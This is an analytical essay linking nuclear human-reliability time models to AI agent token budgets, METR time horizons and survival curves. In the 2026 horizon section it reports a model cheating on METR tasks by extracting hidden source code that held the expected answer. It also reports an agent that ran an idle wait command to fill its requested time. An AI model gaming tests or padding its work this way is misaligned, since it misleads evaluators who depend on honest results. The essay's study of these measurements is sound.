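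When the deadline is fixed and the time required is lognormal, the IDHEAS-ECA calculation becomes the HCR/ORE formula from 1992. The main differences are that IDHEAS-ECA lets the deadline vary and counts the time until the plant reaches a safe condition. If the operators have to cool the reactor down, the time required includes the whole cooldown, which can take much longer than starting it.

### Too little time and time pressure

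A crew can have enough time and still do worse because it feels rushed. It might skip a check or settle on the first explanation that fits, and close the wrong valve with minutes still left. A crew that doesn't know its deadline may hurry even when it has hours.

IDHEAS-ECA puts these effects in separate terms. Pt is estimated for people working at a normal pace without complications, while time pressure is one of the 20 performance-influencing factors and raises Pc. If time pressure doubled Pc from 1% to 2% in the example above, Pt would stay at 8% and the total would rise from about 9% to just under 10%. SPAR-H similarly uses its available-time factor for the amount of time available and counts both real and perceived time pressure as stress, which has a multiplier of 2 when high and 5 when extreme.

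Separating Pt from Pc matters most when the deadline is very short. Franklin, Grasso and Levine (2022), in *Human Reliability Analysis of See-and-Flee Actions*, applied IDHEAS-ECA to workers at nuclear fuel facilities who must escape after noticing a release of hazardous material, such as uranium hexafluoride. They gave the workers 60 seconds and analysed a confined space, a large space and an outdoor area. They calculated Pt once for the whole escape, because all its tasks share the same 60 seconds, but calculated Pc from the separate tasks. They used a single value for the time available, so Pt will be too low if the real limit is sometimes shorter.

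The two terms miss some failures. Suppose a crew makes a mistake, notices it and starts again, but then misses the deadline. The crew would have succeeded with more time or without the mistake. Pt leaves out such complications, and Pc assumes there is enough time. An analyst can try to allow for this case when judging whether a crew could recover from an error, but the formula doesn't calculate it.

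### Estimating the time required and the time available

IDHEAS-ECA requires two distributions, whereas SPAR-H requires a rough comparison, and few plants have the data to estimate those distributions. The NRC therefore commissioned work from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, which fitted several distributions to the completion times from EPRI's Operator Reliability Experiments. The lognormal fitted best, with a spread σ of 0.28. An analyst who has only a typical completion time can use it as the median, with this σ. If the only estimate is a cautious one, meaning a time that 95% of crews would meet, the analyst can divide it by 1.585 to get the median.

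Pt depends heavily on the spread of the time required. In the NRC's example, a median of 20 minutes and a 95th percentile of 24 correspond to a σ of only 0.11. With PNNL's σ of 0.28 and the lognormal time available, Pt would rise from 0.3% to more than 8%. The example only illustrates the calculation, but an analyst might well write down a similarly narrow range after asking operators how long a job takes.

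Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, describe how to adapt the general distribution to a particular task. They separate the variation between crews, which remains even when the analyst knows the conditions, from the effects of the conditions themselves. The analyst estimates the variation between crews from completion times in simulated accidents, then adjusts the distribution using research on how much each condition slows people down. They also warn that a single estimate, whether a mean or a maximum, can hide the risk from variation among crews and plant conditions.

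*Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes how PNNL asked experts for practical advice on estimating both times. Four HRA specialists from the NRC and two risk-assessment experts from industry took part in a two-and-a-half-hour workshop, and two more people from industry answered by email. The participants discussed good practice and pitfalls but did not provide numbers, so the exercise can't be used to check the value of 0.28.

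*InSight-R* (2025), a framework for finding risky sequences of operator actions in digital control rooms, adopts that value and calls 0.28 an empirically validated constant for nuclear operations. The NRC cautions that the data came from actions inside control rooms, and that using the same spread for work elsewhere in the plant, where completion times may vary more, could make Pt too optimistic.

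### What a time multiplier assumes

Analysts who use a multiplier for time assume that more time never makes an error more likely, that it changes the error probability by the same ratio whatever the baseline, and that its effect does not depend on other conditions.

The first assumption is plausible for most emergencies, but the SPAR-H guidance gives reasons to doubt it. Whaley and colleagues say that a little stress can improve performance, that long duty hours cause fatigue, and that people monitoring a display continuously get worse at it after about half an hour. An analyst can account for fatigue under another factor, but the time multiplier only falls as available time increases. Similarly, a later deadline can't raise Pt. The assumption is also doubtful for language models, whose accuracy on some tasks falls as they reason for longer.

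The second assumption can't hold everywhere. Barely adequate time multiplies the probability of a diagnosis error by 10, and a missing procedure multiplies it by 50. With a baseline of 0.01, the product is 0.01 × 10 × 50 = 5, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the ratio has to shrink as the baseline rises.

IDHEAS-ECA shows another way the ratio can vary. For a task with a median of 20 minutes and PNNL's spread of 0.28, moving a fixed deadline from 30 to 40 minutes reduces Pt from 7.4% to 0.7%. If Pc is 1%, the total drops from 8.3% to 1.7%, a fivefold improvement. If Pc is 10%, the total drops only from 16.6% to 10.6%, because the crew would often get the task wrong even with enough time.

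SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA treat extra time differently. In SPAR-H, it lowers the probability of a wrong diagnosis, to as little as a hundredth of the nominal value. In IDHEAS-ECA, it stops the crew from running out of time but doesn't change Pc unless the analyst has grounds to expect a recovery. The NRC interprets SPAR-H's multipliers of 0.1 and 0.01 as credit for recovery, since a crew with spare time may notice and correct its mistake. But to credit recovery, IDHEAS-ECA also requires a way back to the point of failure, a signal that something is wrong, and someone responsible for watching for that signal. A crew with a faulty gauge may have none of these, even with five spare hours. The NRC gives no standard values for recovery because its staff had not studied the subject thoroughly enough.

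The methods treat the factors as independent, but Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the factors may not act independently or multiply, and leave the question to further research. The history of SPAR-H makes overlap likely. In 1995, a high-threat situation with adequate time had a single multiplier of 5 for complexity, stress and workload together. When the developers split that factor, extreme stress and high complexity each got a multiplier of 5. An analyst who now selects both gets a combined multiplier of 25, even with nominal time.

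To limit double counting, analysts following the guidance should penalise a condition only if it affects performance in its own right. If a crew's main difficulty is that it has five minutes to act, the analyst should use the time factor. If the main difficulty is several simultaneous faults with misleading instruments, the analyst should use the complexity factor, even though complexity also makes the task slower. Two analysts may still disagree about which difficulty is the main one.

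IDHEAS-ECA reduces the problem by adding the effects of most factors instead of multiplying them. If time pressure doubles the error probability and noise triples it, adding the two increases gives a factor of 4, while multiplying would give 6. The NRC concedes that adding may also give the wrong combined effect when factors interact, and that some of the weights are not based on error data. For those weights, the staff assumed an increase of 10% or 20% until data become available.

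## What counts as time for an AI model

In a control room, the same clock measures how long a crew takes and how long it has, so an analyst can subtract one from the other. For AI agents, people treat at least five quantities as "time", and no fixed rate converts one into another.

Task length is the time a skilled human needs to complete a task. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, usually measures it by timing people who have the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and are asked to finish as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these times probably overstate how long an expert would take, because the people tested know less about the job than someone who does it every day. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

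Step count is the number of successive actions a task needs, such as opening a file or running a test. Tokens generated include the model's reasoning trace. Running time is the time elapsed from start to finish, so it depends on how fast the hardware produces tokens and how long the tools take. Money is the amount charged for the run.

Task length and running time are the easiest to confuse, because both are measured in minutes. A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the agent itself may finish such a task in ten minutes. A note from METR (2026) describes the horizon as an amount of serial human labour, and lists reading it as the time an agent can work alone among the common mistakes.

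Token count, number of turns and cost are related, but they can also diverge. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), which tested 35 successive releases of a coding agent, found a correlation of 0.94 between tokens and the number of turns. The link is partly mechanical, because the software sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads a total of 110,000 tokens over ten turns but 420,000 over twenty. Cutting tokens does not always reduce the cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool output raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns working out what was missing and reading it again.

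Each quantity can describe what a task demands, and all but task length can also describe what someone supplies:

| Quantity | Demand | Supply |
|---|---|---|
| Human crew's minutes | Time required | Time available |
| Human task length | Minutes a skilled person needs | None |
| Step count | Steps the task needs | Limit on steps |
| Tokens | Tokens this agent needs to finish | Token limit |
| Running time | Minutes this agent needs to finish | Time limit or deadline |
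| Money | Cost for this agent to finish | Spending limit |

The number of tokens an agent used should not be counted as either the time available or the time required. If the run succeeded, the number shows only what the agent needed on that occasion. If the run failed after 80,000 tokens, the agent might have needed 90,000, or it might never have succeeded.

### The margin between need and budget

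Let N be the number of tokens an agent needs to finish a task and B its token limit. The margin is B − N, and the probability that the agent runs short is P(N > B). This probability is the IDHEAS-ECA time term with tokens in place of minutes.

Suppose N is lognormal with a median of 50,000 tokens and a spread σ of 0.3. With a limit of 50,000 tokens, the agent runs out half the time, and with a limit of 100,000, about 1% of the time. The task, and so its length in human hours, is the same in both cases. If the limit stays at 100,000 but the agent gets a harder task with a median need of 100,000 tokens, it again runs out half the time.

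So neither task length nor a reasoning budget can serve alone as the time-available factor. Its counterpart is the margin between N and B, measured in the same unit for one agent on one task.

Many benchmarks record how long people take on each task, but these times are only a rough guide to N. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source software, and compared the agents' token use with experts' estimates of how long a developer would need. The rank correlation was only 0.32 (Kendall's τ). About 7% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task rated over an hour, and 11% of the tasks rated over an hour took fewer than the average task rated under 15 minutes. An analyst who has only the human time can tell roughly which tasks are bigger, but not how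 many tokens to allow for any one of them.

### One formula with opposite meanings

A time-reliability curve and a curve of agent success against task length can have exactly the same equation. Take the simplest case, in which the curve halves over every interval h:

S(x) = 0.5^(x/h)

With γ = 0 and β = 1, the HCR model's Weibull formula becomes S = 2^(−x/h), where x is the time available to a crew, h is the median response time, and S is the probability that the crew has not yet responded. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) fits the same equation to METR's data on AI agents, with x as the task length, h as the 50% time horizon, and S as the probability that the agent has not yet failed.

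With h at 10 minutes, S is 12.5% at 30 minutes and 1.6% at an hour. For a crew with an hour to respond, that 1.6% is the probability of failure, but for an agent with an hour-long task it is the probability of success. This is because S is the probability that the crew has not yet responded correctly, or that the agent has not yet made an error. The agent's failure probability is therefore 1 − S, and anyone who put S into a plant risk model as the agent's non-response probability would wrongly conclude that the agent gets more reliable as its tasks get longer.

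The horizontal axes also differ, since the crew's axis measures the time available and the agent's measures the time the task requires. An analyst could make the two more alike by fixing a crew's deadline and lengthening its job, which makes failure more likely, as it does for the agent. But the crew would then fail because it ran out of time, whereas running out of budget probably explains few of the agents' failures in METR's study, since Ord points out that the study lists lax resource limits among the ways its tasks differ from real work.

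### Cases that test the definitions

Some tasks are quick for people and slow or impossible for models. Ord gives simple spatial reasoning as an example, and rote mathematics as an example of the opposite. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) found twelve tasks in SWE-bench Verified that needed changes to at most eight lines of code and that human raters expected to take less than an hour. None of the 19 agents in their data solved any of them. The best agents found the right file every time, but in ten of the twelve cases they misjudged where or how far to change the program, often treating a symptom instead of the cause. For such tasks N may not exist, because the agent might not succeed with any number of tokens. Task length would be a poor proxy for N here, and the failures look more like a crew misdiagnosing a problem than running out of time.

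Running attempts in parallel increases the total number of tokens available, but not the tokens or time available to each attempt. Ten simultaneous attempts with 30,000 tokens and five minutes each use 300,000 tokens and cost ten times as much as one, but still take only five minutes. If every attempt needs 40,000 tokens, all ten run out. If the need varies between attempts, with a median of 40,000 tokens and a σ of 0.3, a single attempt has a 17% chance of needing under 30,000, and the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts does is 84%. This is more like having ten crews with the same deadline, plus someone who can recognise the right answer, than one crew with ten times as long. An analyst therefore needs to record the limit per attempt and the number of attempts separately.

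An agent may also stop with budget left. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents to work on 222 tasks for a stated period, with three different periods for each task. When given a task's longest period, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 stopped early 89% of the time, typically after about a third of the period. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of all its runs within 5% of the requested time, but in 14 of the 158 runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish and then ran a command that only waited. In HRA, time that the crew leaves unused still counts as available. By the same rule, an agent that gives a wrong answer with most of its budget unspent has made an error with a positive margin. The agents in this experiment also had more time than the requested period, because the only forced stop came at twice the task's longest period. They didn't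 know about that limit.

The last case is a full context window. The window limits how much text a model can take in at once, and files and test results fill it along with the agent's own reasoning. An agent with a 200,000-token window that has read 150,000 tokens of files has at most 50,000 left for everything else, whatever its budget. Some budgets don't count text that comes from outside the agent. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) counts the agent's own reasoning and code against the budget, but not the task description or the replies from its environment. Such an agent could fill its window while most of its budget remains. B therefore has to be whichever limit the agent would reach first. Software can make room by deleting or summarising old text, but the agent may then have to read some of it again, which raises N.

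### How many tokens successful and failed runs use

Bai and colleagues ran every model four times on each task. On average, the run with the most tokens used about twice as many as the run with the fewest. If token use is roughly lognormal, this corresponds to a σ of about 0.3, close to the 0.28 that PNNL found for the completion times of control-room crews. The similarity may be a coincidence, and it does not extend to the extremes. Some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same task, which would practically never happen with a σ of 0.3. The counts also include failed runs and text that the model read repeatedly, so they are only a rough guide to the spread of N.

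Failed runs usually use more tokens than successful ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested four coding agents on bugs that need changes in several places and found that failed repairs took longer and cost 1.3 to 5.4 times as much as successful ones. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), where agents revise a program over several rounds, failing attempts produced 1.1 to 3.1 times as many output tokens as passing ones in the same round. Comparisons between whole systems also show little benefit from using more tokens. In *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark on diagnosing and repairing faults in running software services, the configuration that used the most tokens did not have the highest success rate. Another configuration came within six percentage points of the highest success rate with a small fraction of the tokens.

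Hard tasks take more work and also fail more often, so a link between token use and failure doesn't show that using more tokens causes failure. Mehtiyev and Assunção analyzed 9,374 runs and found that, for each of the 19 agents, failed runs had between 14% and 112% more steps than successful ones. But when they held difficulty constant by comparing different agents on the same task, the successful agents took more steps, 44.0 on average against 39.6. This second result may only reflect that better agents tend to take more steps.

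In the four repeated runs by Bai and colleagues, the agent and the task stayed the same. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. The more expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file, so at least some of the extra tokens went to repeated work. Even this comparison doesn't show the effect of a bigger budget, because the expensive runs used more tokens without being given a higher limit, just as a crew that took 25 minutes may have had the same deadline as one that took ten.

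Ofengenden and Andriushchenko varied how long they asked agents to work, which may not be the same as varying the time available. The longest period they requested was typically 16 times the shortest. Each agent scored the same with both periods on nearly two-thirds of tasks and higher with the longer one on about a quarter. Astra actually worked about 12 times longer when asked for the longer period, and it scored lower on about 13% of tasks. Each agent ran each task only once per period, so some of the increases and decreases could be due to chance.

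### Whether agents know what they have left

Unlike a crew that can look at a clock, a language model doesn't directly perceive how much time passes while it produces tokens. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) points out that a model could estimate this time from the length of its output if it knew its speed. But it can't tell how long a user spent typing a message. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) tested four families of models on 68 tasks. The models did no better than chance at picking the slower of two tasks when the more complicated-looking one wasn't necessarily slower.

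Agents estimate how long a run took much more accurately when their records contain timestamps or similar clues. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long a finished run had taken. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, was typically off by a factor of 1.07 with its normal records and by a factor of 5.38 after the researchers removed these clues.

Tokens are closer to what a model processes, but models predict those badly too. Bai and colleagues found that the correlation between an agent's forecast and its actual token use never exceeded 0.39, and that every model tended to forecast too few tokens. Yet when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked for forecasts in minutes, most were too high (83% of Sol's, 66% of Astra's and 63% of Fable's). The two studies used different models and tasks, so the unit may not explain the difference. Still, an analyst can't assume that an agent's forecasts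 err in the same direction in every unit.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how well models forecast their remaining needs during a run. They recorded complete runs by five models, then replayed each run turn by turn and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. Three of the test environments involved puzzles, web searches and software bugs. The fourth simulated a warehouse, where the budget was money, weeks and storage space instead of tokens. In all four environments, every model underestimated its remaining need more often than it overestimated it. On the software bugs, the range contained the true figure in only 6.5% to 44.3% of cases, depending on the model.

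In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated success as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping a run at the first "impossible" rating would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Developers can give an agent a running count of its budget, which it otherwise lacks. The system in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) shows the agent at every turn how much of its budget for each tool it has used and how much remains. This doesn't change B, but it may change how the agent works, and therefore N or the chance of an error. IDHEAS-ECA similarly treats time pressure on crews separately from the time available.

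### What the comparison assumes

Anyone who treats the margin as the AI counterpart of the time-available factor relies on four premises:

1. The time required is measurable. For a given agent and task, successful runs need some distribution of tokens, minutes or money, which an analyst can estimate in advance and which doesn't shift when the limit changes.
2. A run fails when its requirement exceeds the supply. An agent that reaches the limit before it has finished has no acceptable answer to submit.
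3. Extra supply does no harm. Raising the limit on a task never makes failure more likely.
4. The ratio is stable across tasks. If halving the supply relative to the requirement doubles the failure rate on the tasks in an experiment, it also doubles the rate on the task the analyst cares about.

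## How success falls as tasks get longer

Most of the evidence on agents and task length comes from METR's time-horizon studies, which use tasks that take people from a second to more than 20 hours. METR sets lax resource limits and checks whether a model had enough tokens before publishing its horizon, so the results mainly reflect the demands of the tasks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

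Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. One of these, rated at 56 minutes, is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, then write a program to do it. The other seven are machine-learning research problems, each with a fixed rating of eight hours.

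The researchers then timed skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.

People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at tasks of a minute or more, and the failed attempts don't count towards a task's length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that accounting for them would raise the agents' horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because the successful times understate the length of tasks that many people fail.

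Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers scored every run as a success or a failure. Where a task had a graded score, they set a pass mark to represent human performance. They then fitted a curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task length, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. p is a logistic function of the logarithm of t. The fit uses the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

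Solving for t gives the horizon for any other success rate p from the same two numbers, as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, that is 15 minutes. If β is 0.7, it is only about 8 minutes, because success falls more gradually with task length and a task has to be much shorter for the agent to reach 80%.

In the 2025 results, the 50% horizon was two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for its o3. Between those models, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the doubling time than in any single horizon, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty and an easier selection would raise every model's horizon. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this, as the doubling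 times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

### Horizons measured in 2026

METR (2026) enlarged the task set in January. This left the estimated doubling time since 2019 at about 196 days but shortened the estimate since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In March, METR removed a penalty on steep curves that it had mistakenly included in the fitting procedure. The penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

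| Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, in the January revision | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, after the March correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure | 11.3 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out runs with cheating | 71 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as success | More than 270 hours |

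Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. METR has only a lower bound on the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which it added in May. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of those tasks is longer than 30 hours, so they provide little evidence of where such a strong model starts to fail.

The three values for GPT-5.6 Sol come from the same set of runs in a June evaluation by METR (2026) and differ only in how METR treats cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one run, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives 11.3 hours with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them removes all the data for several informative long tasks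 and widens the interval to 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents newer evidence from METR's tests of public models. The update adds open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

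### Hazard rates and three possible curves

A time horizon is one point on the curve of success probability against task length, and an analyst needs the rest of the curve to find the failure probability for a particular task. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long patients live or machines last, describes such curves with a hazard rate, which is the rate of failing at a given point in a task if no failure has occurred before it. If S(t) is the probability of getting through the first t minutes without failing, the hazard rate is −S′(t)/S(t), where S′(t) is the slope of the curve. For METR's agents, t is measured in minutes of human work.

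Three curves are in use for METR's data. All of them can be written with the 50% horizon h, and 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2:

| Curve | Success at length t | Hazard rate at t |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.5^(t/h) | 0.693/h |
| Weibull | 0.5^((t/h)^k) | 0.693 × (k/h) × (t/h)^(k−1) |
| Log-logistic | 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β) | (β/h) × (t/h)^(β−1) / (1 + (t/h)^β) |

The exponential curve has a constant hazard rate, while the Weibull curve's rate changes as a power of t. The Weibull formula is the HCR formula without a minimum response time and with k in place of β. If k is 1, the curve is exponential. The hazard rate rises as the task goes on if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. With k at 0.6, the rate at 100 minutes is 40% of the rate at 10 minutes.

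METR's curve is log-logistic. Its hazard rate falls throughout if β is 1 or less, and rises then falls if β is greater than 1.

Take an agent with a 50% horizon of an hour. With k at 0.6 and β at 0.73, the Weibull and log-logistic curves also agree on an 80% horizon of nine minutes. At other lengths, the three curves give these success rates:

| Task length | Exponential | Weibull | Log-logistic |
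|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.9% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| 10 minutes | 89% | 79% | 79% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 27% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 2.6% | 12% |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves are very hard to tell apart with only a few dozen results on tasks between ten minutes and four hours. But for a 16-hour task, the log-logistic predicts more than four times as many successes as the Weibull.

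### From a constant rate to a declining one

In his 2025 analysis, Ord compared the exponential with METR's log-logistic curve on six agents. He judged that the exponential fitted about equally well overall, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. He didn't run a formal test and recommended that someone do so. A constant hazard rate implies that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes, compared with the 15 minutes METR had measured.

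Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of subtasks that must all succeed. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length therefore squares the probability of success. Ord also took the pattern as a sign that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes, since agents that could correct a failed subtask would succeed more often on long tasks.

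The people in METR's study did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%.

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found that k was below 1 for every model. His estimates for leading models ranged from about 0.6 to 0.9, compared with about 0.37 for people. In February, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that hazard rates probably decline, because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because the exponential is a special case of the Weibull curve, which therefore always fits at least as well.

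When a person and an agent have the same 50% horizon, the person's lower k means a higher success rate on tasks longer than that horizon and a lower rate on shorter ones. Suppose an agent with k at 0.6 and a person with k at 0.37 both have a 50% horizon of an hour. On an eight-hour task, the agent would succeed 9% of the time and the person 22%. On a task of seven and a half minutes, the agent would succeed 82% of the time and the person 73%.

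Ord also notes that k has changed little as models have improved. Newer models have longer horizons because their hazard rate is lower by about the same factor at every point in a task. Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled him. Its 50% horizon was high for its 80% horizon, so he expected its k to be closer to the human value, but the estimated k was similar to that of other agents. He suspects there are too few data to fit individual models well.

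METR's March comparison of curves supports that suspicion. METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each type of curve to the remaining results, and used it to predict results on the omitted family. Log-logistic curves with the same slope for every model predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. The Weibull and the ordinary log-logistic predicted about equally well.

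Hamilton also found little difference between the two, with a slight advantage for the log-logistic. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he considers it more plausible before seeing the data. The choice makes a moderate difference to the 50% horizon, which varied by a factor of about 1.5 across all the reasonable curves METR tried for Opus 4.6. The difference is much larger at high success rates, and at 99% Ord puts the Weibull horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic one.

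### Do agents become safer as they go on?

A declining hazard rate does not necessarily mean that an agent which has survived the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second. It could be less likely to fail, because by then it may have understood the problem and written tests that catch its errors. A supervisor who believed the risk had fallen might watch an agent closely at the start and then leave it alone.

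But the curves are fitted to whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong, and they combine results from different tasks. The hazard rate in the second hour comes from comparing success on one-hour tasks with success on two-hour tasks, which are not just the one-hour tasks with another hour added.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a declining hazard rate even if no run becomes safer as it goes on. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard and half are easy. An agent has a constant 50% chance of failing in each hour of work on a hard task, and a constant 10% chance on an easy one.

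| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average success | Apparent failure rate in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 81% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 12.5% | 73% | 43% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 66% | 36% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 43% | 22% | 11% |

The last column shows the drop in average success over the final hour, as a share of average success at the start of that hour. At two hours, for example, the rate is 24%, because success has dropped 17 points from 70% to 53%. The rate declines because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early. By four hours, 91% of its successes are on easy tasks, so the rate approaches the easy group's 10%. A Weibull curve through the one-hour and eight-hour averages would have a k of 0.70, within the range Hamilton found for leading models.

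The same happens in any mixture of constant hazard rates. At each point, the overall rate is the average of the individual rates, weighted by the number of surviving runs in each group. It falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates among the survivors, so it keeps falling until only one rate is left. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. He also suggested that a mixture could explain the human results, since METR's human curve combines people of different abilities.

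There is good evidence that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each task had a 50% chance of success, six runs of the same task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time.

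Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar pattern across 228 tasks and 26 models. A model's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed for 83% of model-task pairs. A curve based only on the model and the task length predicted about 60%.

These results make a mixture likely, but they don't prove that the hazard rate is constant within each task. An agent that always fails a particular task may face a single obstacle it can't get past, so its hazard rate is close to zero until it reaches the obstacle, and then failure is certain. On other tasks, the hazard rate might really fall as the agent works, and the pooled curve would look much the same.

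Errors in the measured task lengths can also make the hazard rate appear to decline. METR estimates that about 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length. Some tasks labelled as eight hours may take only three, and an agent's successes on them make long tasks look easier than they are. To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more random error to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to the horizons expected with no error.

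With a Weibull curve, this correction cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 39%, to 6 hours 49 minutes, and raised its 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 14 minutes. Based on these figures, k would rise from about 0.5 to about 0.66, so part of the apparent decline in the hazard rate would come from errors in timing the tasks. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

Occasional failures on trivial tasks have a similar effect. Suppose an agent misreads the instructions 2% of the time, whatever the task's length. These failures already show up on tasks of a few seconds, so the hazard rate seems to start high and then drop. METR tested how much the short tasks matter by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changes only improved its results.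 With no failures on short tasks to fit, the curve could fall more steeply.

A direct test would find the point in each run where the agent made a mistake it never recovered from, and compare how often these mistakes occur in the early and late stages of the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues examined a small sample of failed runs, but they recorded why the runs failed, not when. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by an early GPT-4 model but only 2 of 32 by OpenAI's later o1, which suggests that newer models adapt better to their mistakes. However, half of o1's failures came from giving up on the task too early.

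### Longer tasks are also harder

Longer tasks in METR's collection tend to need different skills as well as more work. One short task is to recognise a shell script in a list of files, which any programmer can do. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a simulation of financial trades 30-fold by writing specialised code for graphics chips. Someone who could do the first task all day might still lack the skill for the second. So when an agent fails the longer task, the result doesn't show whether it lacked the skill or had too many chances to make a mistake.

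METR's definition of a task strengthens this link between length and difficulty. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. A long task must be coherent work that can't easily be divided, such as debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new problem. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but it excludes the tasks an analyst would need to measure the effect of length by itself, which are long only because they contain many easy pieces.

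Difficulty can vary just as much when the length stays the same. On the five eight-hour machine-learning problems that remained in METR's collection in 2026, Opus 4.5 had success rates of 0%, 25%, 25%, 50% and 100%. Of the four that Opus 4.5 had not always solved, Opus 4.6 solved three every time and the other 86% of the time. These problems are among the few public tasks in the collection. When METR left out all the public tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the model is simply good at this kind of optimisation problem.

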